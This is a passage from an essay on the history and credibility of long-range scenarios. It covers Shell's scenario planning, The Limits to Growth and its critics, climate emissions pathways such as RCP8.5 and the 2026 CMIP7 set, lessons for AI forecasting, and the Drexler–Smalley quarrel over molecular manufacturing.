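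The best evidence for this view is that the legend of Wack appeared late. Shell insiders published articles on the scenarios in 1979 and 1980, presenting them as a sober way to think about oil supply and demand, and neither article mentioned Wack. Napier Collyns, a former team member then doing public relations for Shell, helped to place Wack's 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. He also suggested Wack as a subject to Harriet Rubin, who was starting a line of business books at Doubleday. Rubin commissioned the journalist Art Kleiner, whose 1989 article portrayed Wack as a corporate heretic whom Eastern mystics had taught to see what others missed. By Fosbrook's account, Kleiner then ghostwrote books for two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Schwartz and Collyns had meanwhile co-founded the Global Business Network, a consulting firm that sold scenarios to large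 companies. Kleiner's later profile in *strategy+business* still credited Wack with foreseeing the uncertainties of modern business. Wack himself denied that there was anything mystical about his search for "remarkable people", by which he meant sharp and curious observers.

This explains how Wack became famous, but companies had taken up scenarios before then. *Scenario planning as communicative action* (Duckett, Mckee et al., 2017) cites a survey in which 75% of Fortune 100 companies said they were using some form of scenario planning by 1981, four years before Wack's articles and eight before Kleiner's. "Some form" may cover a great deal, but publicity in the late 1980s cannot have caused this early adoption. Fosbrook could reply that Kahn was already a celebrity when nearly a hundred corporations sponsored his study of the business environment. Personal authority would then still matter,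 but it would be Kahn's, and it would have had its effect well before the publishing boom at the centre of Fosbrook's argument.

Scenario planning also spread because it became easy to teach. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, describe how Schwartz's 1991 book popularised the two-by-two matrix. A group picks two important uncertainties, gives each two possible outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Consultants could demonstrate this quickly to clients in any industry, and universities added it to their courses. Wack had tried much the same exercise in France and found it useless. Fame probably made scenarios attractive to executives, and the matrix let ordinary consultants supply them without the months of analysis that had gone into Shell's.

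### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Few researchers have tested this. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a literature review, calls the evidence on outcomes insufficient and possibly unreliable, because so much of it comes from practitioners describing their own projects. Spaniol and Rowland quote similar verdicts, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 complaint that consultants pressed for proof had offered "only anecdotes, invariably self-promoting ones".

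Most of the more favourable evidence is about thinking rather than results. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies which found that formal work on the future helped firms notice and interpret change, influence others and learn. A firm could gain all these benefits without making better decisions, and companies that have paid for such work have a reason to speak well of it. Paul Schoemaker's experiments on MBA students, published in 1993, looked at overconfidence and at the conjunction fallacy, which the professional forecasters in Istanbul had committed. A vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely, which could help a manager who had ignored the event but mislead one who had already judged its likelihood reasonably.

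A convincing test would assign similar teams at random to plan with or without scenarios and compare how their decisions turned out. This could take decades for long-range plans. Companies can reasonably use scenarios in the meantime if their managers find them helpful, but Duckett and colleagues argue that governments need a higher standard. Policymakers should be able to see who took part in a scenario exercise and how their assumptions shaped its conclusions, because those conclusions may affect people who had no say in them.

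### A field that complains about itself

Scholars of scenario planning have long criticized the state of their own field. In 2001 Antonio Martelli wrote of its "methodological chaos", and a year later Thomas Chermack called the state of its theory "dismal". Others complained that researchers could not agree on what a scenario was. Spaniol and Rowland found many articles repeating these remarks, often to justify a new theory or a new classification of methods. The new classifications were meant to reduce the confusion, but together they added to it. Spaniol and Rowland list more than twenty, including the one in *Scenario types and techniques*.

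Spaniol and Rowland suggest that the complaint survives partly because it is useful. Researchers can use it to persuade editors and reviewers that a new paper is needed, and many reviewers have justified their own work in the same way. Spaniol and Rowland say researchers could either stop complaining and treat the variety as a strength, or accept the complaint, stop inventing theories and test the ones they have. They do not choose between these options, but only the second would show which methods work. Such testing is difficult, as Martelli had already pointed out, because clients own most scenario studies and outside researchers cannot check them.

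The dispute over definitions was the easier one to settle. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) analysed how published work completes the phrase "a scenario is" and found broad agreement that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and outside forces, and one of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. They advised colleagues to stop claiming that the field was confused. Chermack (2019), in *Response to Spaniol and Rowland*, disputed their claims about definitions, theory and methods. Spaniol and Rowland's definition fits Shell's sets of scenarios well but a single best-guess story such as *AI 2027* poorly. Agreement on a definition also does not show whether scenarios help anyone.

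### The price of making no predictions

Planners who promise only plausible stories can raise possibilities that a cautious forecaster would leave out, and events cannot prove them wrong. Fosbrook remarks that the Global Business Network, which had profited from the rise in technology shares, failed to foresee their collapse in 2000. Its consultants did not claim to predict, so this was not a failure by the standards of scenario planning. By the same standards, Shell cannot count the oil shock of 1973 as a success, although the method's reputation depends heavily on it.

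Albright could score Kahn and Wiener's forecasts field by field because they had committed to a list of innovations. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, but these had no stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether its planners were well calibrated or improved with practice.

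## The Limits to Growth and climate scenarios, 1972–2026

Shell's planners based their scenarios on what they reasoned oil producers would want. Other scenario writers used computers to project dozens of interacting quantities a century ahead. *The Limits to Growth*, written by a small team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this for the world economy in 1972, and leading economists dismissed the result. Climate scientists also simulate the world to 2100 and beyond, but governments accept their work as the scientific basis for climate policy. Both the MIT team and the climate scientists had to guess about population, technology and politics.

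### How World3 worked

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented the results of an MIT study sponsored by the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The study used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. To keep the model understandable, the team left out national borders and treated all minerals and fuels as one resource.

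World3 consists of feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point. Some loops reinforce growth, as when factories produce the machinery for more factories. Others restrain it, as when a larger population has less food per person and more people die. The restraining loops often act late. Pollution may take decades to harm health, and in the model, families that grow richer take a generation or two to want fewer children. Growth can therefore overshoot a limit before these loops slow it.

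The team's "standard run" assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked for a century. In this scenario, industry grows until it has used up the easily mined resources. Turner (2008) explains in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, but 60% once only a quarter remain. Too little capital is left to replace worn-out machines, so industry collapses, and farming fails for lack of fertiliser and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls.

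*The Limits to Growth* assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Doubling that supply in the model still led to collapse, now mainly because of pollution. The extra resources helped so little because use grew exponentially. If use rises by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 61 years and a 500-year supply about 78.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and showed only general tendencies, much as we know that a ball thrown upwards will come down but not exactly where it will land. But they also wrote that, without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a projection, because it depends on a stated assumption, but a very confident one. They justified this confidence by arguing that the structure of the model's feedback loops mattered much more than the exact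 numbers. Some of the numbers were guesses, including the effect of pollution on life expectancy.

### Nordhaus and the Sussex group

The economist William Nordhaus made his first attack in 1973, in an article subtitled "Measurement without Data". His main target was World2, an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, which the *Limits* team had developed into World3. Nordhaus wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" in it came from actual data or empirical studies. When he plotted Forrester's assumed link between living standards and birth rates against figures from real countries, the two looked nothing alike.

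Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had tested one equation with everything else held constant, whereas in the full model food, crowding and pollution also affect births. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *Limits*, writes in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that Forrester then ran the whole model and got birth rates that roughly followed the real pattern. Forrester was right about the graph, but a rough resemblance is a weak test, and it did not answer the complaint that nobody had estimated the equations statistically. Bardi also suspects that the journal that published Nordhaus refused Forrester's reply, though he has no record that Forrester submitted it there.

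Nordhaus's more important objection concerned technology. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the argument to a short equation. Let *g* be the yearly growth of output per person, *n* population growth, *μ* the share of remaining resources used each year and *h* the rate of technological progress. With his estimates of how much labour, capital, land and resources each contribute to output,

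*g* = −0.25*n* − 0.125*μ* + 1.25*h*.

If population grows by 1% a year and the economy uses 0.5% of its remaining resources each year, output per person shrinks by about 0.3% a year indefinitely without technological progress. Output per person grows instead if the rate of technological progress, *h*, is above 0.25% a year. Nordhaus put the historical rate in developed countries at 1–2%. A modeller who leaves out continuing progress will therefore project decline, even though progress at anything like the historical rate would produce growth.

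This equation assumes that labour and capital can replace scarce resources fairly easily. Nordhaus acknowledged that decline could follow if some resource had no adequate substitute, or if pollution had a catastrophic threshold and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output. Prices could signal such scarcity but could not remove it. He concluded that theory alone could not settle the dispute, and that critics would have gone too far had they called collapse impossible.

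Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique of *The Limits to Growth* in 1973, reissued abroad as *Models of Doom*. They questioned the data and the political assumptions, and found that adding steady technical progress to the model could postpone collapse indefinitely. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls the critique the most carefully argued rebuttal.

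The two teams had treated technology differently. In one run, the MIT team cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its former level from 1975. If output grows by 4% a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, and total pollution returns to its starting level. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4% every year, the total never rises. The disagreement depended on whether such improvement could continue for a century, which neither team could show from its data. In a reply printed with the Sussex critique, the MIT team doubted that any objective test could settle the matter, because the two sides had different views of humanity's place in nature.

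MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, reads the Sussex book as a way of setting the boundaries of the new field of innovation studies. On his account, the Sussex critics demanded precise data from their opponents while putting mathematical faith in technical progress themselves, and the title *Models of Doom* helped portray the MIT team as doomsayers. The double standard he identifies is real, though he openly dislikes the optimism he describes.

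The MIT team also made itself easy to criticize by appealing to the public before it had convinced the experts, as the phrenologist George Combe had done. *The Limits to Growth* sold over 10 million copies, but the detailed technical account did not come out until 1974. Experts outside the dispute also had doubts. In a RAND paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated what their model could do for policymakers.

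### What fifty years of data can show

In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, growth continues into the early twenty-first century and collapse comes around mid-century. Turner shows that many critics were wrong to claim later that the book had predicted collapse by 2000. Some of the confusion arose from a table of mineral reserves in the book, which critics read as a list of dates when the world would run out of each mineral.

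Turner compared data for 1970–2000 with three of the original scenarios. The model's builders had used data up to 1970, so these were new observations. The standard run fitted them well, and by 2000 it was within about 5% of the measured food supply per person and 15% of industrial output per person. It also closely matched world population, partly because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the two errors happened to cancel out. The other two scenarios, one with sweeping technological improvement and one in which societies deliberately stabilised population and consumption, fitted the data less well.

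Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data and the 2004 version of World3. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), her article on the results, reports that the data were close to all four scenarios she tested. Two fit best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. She could not tell which was closer because the two hardly diverge before 2020. Even so, she concluded that economic growth would probably halt within two decades.

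Neither comparison provides much evidence about whether collapse will happen. Before resources become scarce, World3 mostly continues the growth of earlier decades, as a model with no limits would. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that World3 is right and an 80% chance that growth will simply continue. If both models fit the data from 1970 to 2000 equally well, those chances should not change. Distinguishing the models requires data from the period when World3 declines and the other model keeps growing. Turner's results do suggest that the world had not adopted the stabilising policies, but they do not show what will happen without them.

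The dates of some of the model's turning points have already passed. By Nordhaus's account, food production per person in the main scenario of the 1992 update peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. The world's actual food supply per person kept rising. The MIT team could answer that it never claimed to know exact dates. But defenders who excuse missed dates for this reason should not treat a good fit before the predicted downturn as strong evidence for the model.

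*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted World3's parameters to match recent data. The recalibrated model still collapses, but its peaks come a few years later, in the coming decade. If world industry and food production keep growing through the late 2030s, the standard run will have been wrong about the period that matters most.

### How climate scientists share scenarios

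The IPCC mainly assesses other people's research, but at first it also produced emissions scenarios. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios from six modelling teams. In 2006 the IPCC left the development of the next set to the research community. Researchers now coordinate this work through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and publish the results.

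Researchers begin a climate scenario by writing a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and climate policy. Teams with integrated assessment models, which link the economy to energy and land use, turn each storyline into yearly emissions. These models are in some ways descendants of World3, and Nordhaus built a famous one. The organisers choose one version of each scenario as the standard and adjust the figures so that all scenarios start from the same recent emissions. Independent groups then run those emissions through their own climate models, and other researchers use the projected temperatures and rainfall to study crops, floods or health.

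Because every group uses the same emissions, differences between their results come from the climate models or from natural variability in the simulated weather. A critic of one climate model can compare it with dozens of others given the same inputs, whereas a critic of World3 had to analyze the MIT model itself or build another. Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many groups share code and ideas, but it is still stronger evidence than a single team's result.

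Climate models can also be checked against the past, because modellers start their simulations in the nineteenth century and can compare the results with measurements. In a study published in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. When the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate, the number rose to 14. Roger Pielke Sr. had proposed this test for "what if" predictions. The result supports the physics in the models even where modellers guessed emissions badly, but it does not show that anyone can predict emissions.

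Outsiders can comment on climate scenarios before they are final. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the latest set. The team held two webinars, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people, opened another to scientists and users, and then went through public review at the journal. However, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of earlier scenarios, reported that until 1 September people could use the new scenario data only for work towards peer-reviewed papers and could not post analyses of them on social media.

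### The 2001 dispute over probabilities

The IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios called all 40 of its scenarios equally sound and deliberately assigned them no probabilities. The IPCC's 2001 assessment combined scenarios with climate models and projected between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that this range was of little use without probabilities. A government might reasonably spend far more to avoid 5.8°C if the chance was one in ten than if it was one in a thousand. Schneider argued that if experts did not estimate the odds, people who knew less would, and many would treat the scenarios as equally likely, although nobody had chosen them to be. A few months later in *Science*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7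 and 4.9°C.

Combining uncertainties also makes the extremes less likely than they look. Suppose that emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them are independent, and that each is equally likely to be low, medium or high. High emissions would then coincide with high sensitivity only one time in nine. A reader who sees only the top and bottom of the range cannot tell how unlikely they are.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the 2000 report, replied in *Nature* that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements or experiments, while society's future happens only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with expert opinion that only looked scientific.

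Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection about repetition is too strict, since people sensibly bet on elections that will happen only once. Their objection about choice is harder to answer. If scientists give high emissions a 10% chance, a minister cannot tell whether they expect coal to become expensive or expect ministers to act. Scientists can instead estimate probabilities conditional on a policy, such as the chance of each emissions level if current laws stay in force. This gives planners some odds without predicting what they will decide. It still requires judgment about technology and growth, and Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that experts had no proven record of judging either.

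Shell's planners had also refused to assign probabilities to their scenarios, but they could explain them to managers in person. Climate scenarios reached thousands of researchers and officials who had never met the people who wrote them.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later adopted four new emissions pathways, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each pathway's name gives the extra heating effect by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 was the highest, near the top of the range that modellers had published for a world without climate policy. Researchers included it to bound the range of outcomes by showing how the climate might respond to very high emissions. Climate modellers also found it convenient because strong warming stands out from natural variability.

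Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests the future to expect if nobody acts. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, had encouraged this in 2011 by calling it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. It was also the only one of the four pathways without policies to limit emissions, so anyone who wanted to compare the others with a no-policy future had no milder one to use.

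Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned RCP8.5's assumptions about coal in 2017. In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. It required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while renewable energy was becoming cheap and global coal use had levelled off. They thought current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, not the nearly 5°C often reported for RCP8.5. They also rated the scenarios' likelihoods, from "highly unlikely" to "likely", which was the kind of information Schneider had asked for in 2001.

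Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions were below the pathway and that higher estimates of land-use emissions had made up the difference. As with World3's population figures, errors in opposite directions had produced a good total. The coal boom that made RCP8.5 extreme was still decades away, so a match up to 2020 could not show whether it would happen. A better defence was that warming might release more carbon from soils and permafrost than models assumed, so lower emissions from human activity could still lead to very high concentrations. This is a reason to study extreme warming, but not to treat RCP8.5 as the expected pathway.

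### What the new scenarios changed

In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues published seven scenarios for CMIP7, the current round of climate modelling. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. In the new "High" scenario, governments roll back climate policy and the growth of renewables slows. The seven scenarios put emissions in 2100 between well below zero, with more carbon removed than released, and about a third above today's level. Preliminary estimates of warming by then range from about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C.

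The bottom of the range also moved, because emissions had not fallen as the lowest earlier scenarios required. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* notes that even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. It also warns that the highest scenario could still bring more than 4°C of warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

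Another change tests more of each model. Most groups had previously given their models carbon dioxide concentrations fixed in advance. Van Vuuren and colleagues now ask them, where possible, to start from emissions and let the model calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. Simulations of the past may then drift from the measured concentration. The organisers want groups to report this error instead of correcting it, since it shows how well a model represents oceans, soils and plants.

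The team still gives no numerical probabilities, because the methods for estimating them require judgments that the field does not widely share. But it defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and expects people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. These are rough probability judgments, and they are oddly conditional on a world where climate change does no damage to the economy. All seven scenarios leave out that damage, which matters most in the hottest ones.

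Opponents of climate policy treated the change as an admission of error. Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group opposed to climate regulation, argued in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had misinformed costly rules. Trump was wrong about the committee, because the scenarios came from a research project outside the IPCC, and about the pathway, which began as a bounding case. But critics could fairly object to studies that had presented the pathway as the expected future.

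Some supporters of climate action made the opposite mistake and credited policy with avoiding all of RCP8.5's warming. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) urged readers to celebrate progress without overstating it. It compared the new middle scenario with the average of earlier no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C of warming, and estimated that policy and technology had lowered expected warming by around 0.7°C. A comparison with RCP8.5 would suggest 1.7°C.

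### What AI forecasters could borrow

AI researchers could use shared inputs, as climate modelers do. A neutral group might publish a few pathways for computing power, research spending and regulation, and independent teams could use them in their own models of AI progress. Any remaining disagreement about when AI would automate coding would then come from the teams' models, not their assumptions about chips. The teams could also run their models on data up to, say, 2022 and compare the results with what followed. Open review and a formal way to retire outdated scenarios wouldn't need any special science either.

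Climate scientists can trust their models partly because physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, and because thermometer records covering much of the globe go back to the nineteenth century. No comparable theory connects computing power to the ability to do research, and METR's measurements of AI time horizons cover only systems released since 2019. An AI scenario is closer to the emissions half of a climate scenario, which depends on technology, money and politics. RCP8.5 went wrong in its emissions assumptions, which accurate physics could not correct.

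The climate procedure is also slow. In the previous round, the last climate simulations came about five years after the first emissions figures, so the opening years of the scenarios were already over when the results came out. The main events of *AI 2027* span less than five years. An AI version of the procedure would need to finish in months, which would leave less time for outside review and for independent teams to build their own models.

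## The exclusion of molecular manufacturing from nanotechnology, 1986–2006

When K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, began to describe machines that would build things molecule by molecule, he had no community of other teams to check his work, unlike climate modellers. He called the idea nanotechnology and made the word famous. By 2003 governments were spending heavily on a field of that name, and its best-known chemist was telling the public that Drexler's machines could never exist.

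### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) for the general public. He cited ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can work. Engineers would first design proteins as simple tools, then use them to make tougher tools from other materials. Eventually they would build an "assembler", which could make almost anything by positioning molecules exactly. Drexler expected assemblers to bring clean and nearly free manufacturing, machines that repair cells and prolong life, and the settlement of space.

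An assembler could also copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one into about 69 billion. The raw materials would eventually run out, but Drexler warned that escaped replicators might first consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". He thought somebody would inevitably develop the technology, so he wanted the United States and its allies to do the research and prepare for the dangers. He gave no date after which the absence of assemblers would prove him wrong that they were possible or inevitable.

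### The technical argument

*Nanosystems* (1992), based on Drexler's doctoral thesis, supplied the calculations for molecular manufacturing. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed "mechanosynthesis", in which a stiff arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the object being built. Because the molecule touches nothing else on the way, most unwanted reactions never start.

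Heat makes everything at this scale jiggle, so the arm has to be stiff enough to hit its target. If *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *s* the arm's stiffness, the typical error in each direction is

σ = √(*kT*/*s*).

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would have a positioning error of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, so it could aim at a particular atom. The formula does not show whether the right reaction would follow, and that question became the main point in dispute.

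Drexler called this kind of work "theoretical applied science". According to a sympathetic article on Nanotechnology Now, its aim was to calculate the least that physically possible devices could do, even though no one could build them yet. *Engines of Creation* promised far more than these modest calculations, which don't show when or how the devices could be built or what they would cost.

Drexler later wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". But Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, says that others had largely left its details unexamined. Jones, a physicist, took part in these debates as a critic, but he thinks it is a serious mistake to write Drexler out of the field's history. A few people did try to check the idea early on. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a technical challenge by the journalist Simson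 Garfinkel (1990) with a reply from Drexler. Its editors remarked that public debate had until then assumed nanotechnology would arrive.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and a short list

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. According to a report cited in an article published by Caltech, he used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. By 2001 he had changed his mind. The introduction to his Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gave "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

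Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and he argued that a robot would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and would not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed it with three further letters and an introduction by Baum, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that his machines had no such fingers. He said they would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, as they do in enzymes' reactions.

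Smalley accepted that an enzyme-like tool could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or silicon crystals. He asked Drexler to explain any way he had of doing such chemistry without water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that chemical groups fixed beside the reacting molecules could do the work of a solvent or catalyst, and that chemists already made diamond and nanotubes from gases. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he said, designers could change the conditions or choose something else to make.

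Smalley thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He thought pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but seldom the desired one.

The argument about fingers was weak against *Nanosystems*, which did not propose them. It was fairer to *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler had described technology as arranging atoms and disease as atoms arranged wrongly. The argument about the short list applied to both books, and the letters did not resolve it. Settling it would have required a catalogue of reactions with measured error rates, and those rates would have to be very low for the manufacturing to work. If a product takes a million steps, an error rate of one in a million per step leaves about 37% of products perfect, while a rate of one in a thousand leaves practically none. Drexler planned to include spare parts so his machines could tolerate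 some failures, but he still needed to know how many failures to expect.

Both men also made arguments unrelated to the chemistry. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed the idea could not work. He described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, most of whom were deeply worried about self-replicating robots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. His most useful suggestion was an independent scientific review, which Smalley ignored in his final letter.

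### The magazine's part in the quarrel

*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that Drexler and Smalley both used their exchange for boundary work, the effort to define what counts as legitimate science. Smalley contrasted "real chemistry" with Drexler's "pretend world". Drexler traced his proposal to the physicist Richard Feynman, who had speculated in 1959 about arranging atoms, and called Smalley's version of it a straw man.

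Kaplan and Radin's more original claim is that the magazine also did boundary work. They call such publications "para-scientific" media, meaning media closely tied to scientific journals that also address people outside the specialism. They argue that the magazine's staff recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complex set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, and that this attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

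Baum's introduction supports this reading. He asks whether assemblers are "physically possible", a yes-or-no question, whereas a research funder would also want to know which reactions might work, how reliably and at what cost. Baum also reports that the two men agreed on a lot. Both thought nanotechnology's benefits almost limitless, and Smalley wrote that *Engines of Creation* had led him into the field. But the magazine did not start the quarrel, since Smalley's "never" and Drexler's open letter both came earlier.

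### How the field used the vision and then disowned it

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the field's history through 16 interviews, 12 congressional hearings, 327 newspaper stories and two decades of articles and newsletters. In the late 1980s newspapers mostly reported Drexler's version of nanotechnology, while the few scientists who had heard of it considered it science fiction. During the 1990s scientists adopted the word but defined it by size, as work on structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, which included much existing physics and chemistry.

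Scientists also drew on some of the excitement. Smalley spoke at conferences of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, in 1995 and 1997, and in 1999 he told Congress that "a golden new era" was about to begin. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that funding for medical research was growing fast while funding for physics and chemistry stagnated, and that a nanotechnology programme was a way to get Congress excited about those two fields. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, quoting Feynman on arranging atoms one by one. A physicist recalled hype "way beyond Drexler" from researchers seeking this money.

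Three months later the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Scientists had recently seen public fear close European markets to genetically modified food, and they worried about their own funding. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Public funding grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005, but the Foresight Institute received none of it. Its members were also absent from the programme's main workshop on social implications, held in the same month as the published exchange with Smalley. By 2005 the institute had largely stopped talking about self-replication.

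*Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (Selin, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion, that speculative claims gave the field legitimacy before people narrowed the word's meaning towards things they could deliver. A commentator in The New Atlantis went further and wrote that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. Jones thinks it is too simple to say that ordinary scientists robbed the visionaries. The sciences that joined the field had their own histories and achievements, and Britain had a government nanotechnology programme by 1988. Drexler had little influence on the laboratory work, but he gave it its name and much of its political appeal.

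Critics used the label "science fiction" to separate molecular manufacturing from nanotechnology. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, cites a 1996 article in *Scientific American* by Gary Stix, who compared Drexler's writing to the novels of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. But López found the same storytelling in mainstream texts, which also jumped from modest laboratory results to visions of a rebuilt world. A government brochure was titled "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", and in it Smalley called nanotechnology "the builder's final frontier". The label therefore wrongly suggested that only Drexler was telling extravagant stories. Critics had better grounds for objecting that Drexler relied on theory and computer models while other scientists did experiments.

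### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticizes people who debate the ethics of remote technologies for first saying that something might become possible and then demanding action as if it were certain. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we would need to prepare now for global abundance and a new kind of economy. Nordmann accepts that such conditional statements can be true, but he objects to then treating the condition as if it were already met.

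Nordmann thought this happened partly because people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what anyone can build, and because they expect sceptics to prove that a technology is impossible. He found the same shift in the burden of proof in an argument about human-level AI. With global warming, by contrast, politicians and the public first asked for evidence that the trend was real. He called ethical concern a scarce resource that remote possibilities can use up. Granqvist and Laurila give the example of a congressional hearing in April 2003, where talk of distant dangers, such as machines surpassing human intelligence, crowded out discussion of whether nanoparticles already in use might be toxic.

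The best reply is that waiting until a danger looks likely may leave too little time to prevent it. Early work is worth doing when it costs less than the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the work would prevent. If the loss would be $10 trillion and early work would prevent 1% of it, spending up to $1 billion is worthwhile at a 1% chance of disaster, and up to $100,000 at a chance of one in a million.

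This justifies a small study at either probability but a large programme only at the higher one, and nobody had a well-founded estimate of the probability of grey goo. Armin Grunwald takes a middle position and accepts speculation if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Nordmann's own demand for evidence was also a good reason to hold the independent review that Drexler had requested, which could have narrowed the range of plausible probabilities for very little money.

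### Whether the exclusion was fair

Congress had asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The National Research Council's committee chose to consider manufacturing systems with molecular precision as well. *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates or speed. It favoured funding experiments, and the Foresight Institute welcomed its call for "proof-of-principle studies".

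Given the evidence in 2003, funders could reasonably refuse to pay for a programme to build assemblers. Drexler had no experimental demonstration, and Jones writes that *Engines of Creation* contained few specifics on which to base laboratory research. But the evidence did not justify concluding that assemblers could never be built. Smalley's best argument showed that mechanosynthesis might be much harder than Drexler believed, which was a reason to test a few reactions. Drexler's association with fringe movements such as cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, made him easier to dismiss but was irrelevant to whether those reactions would work.

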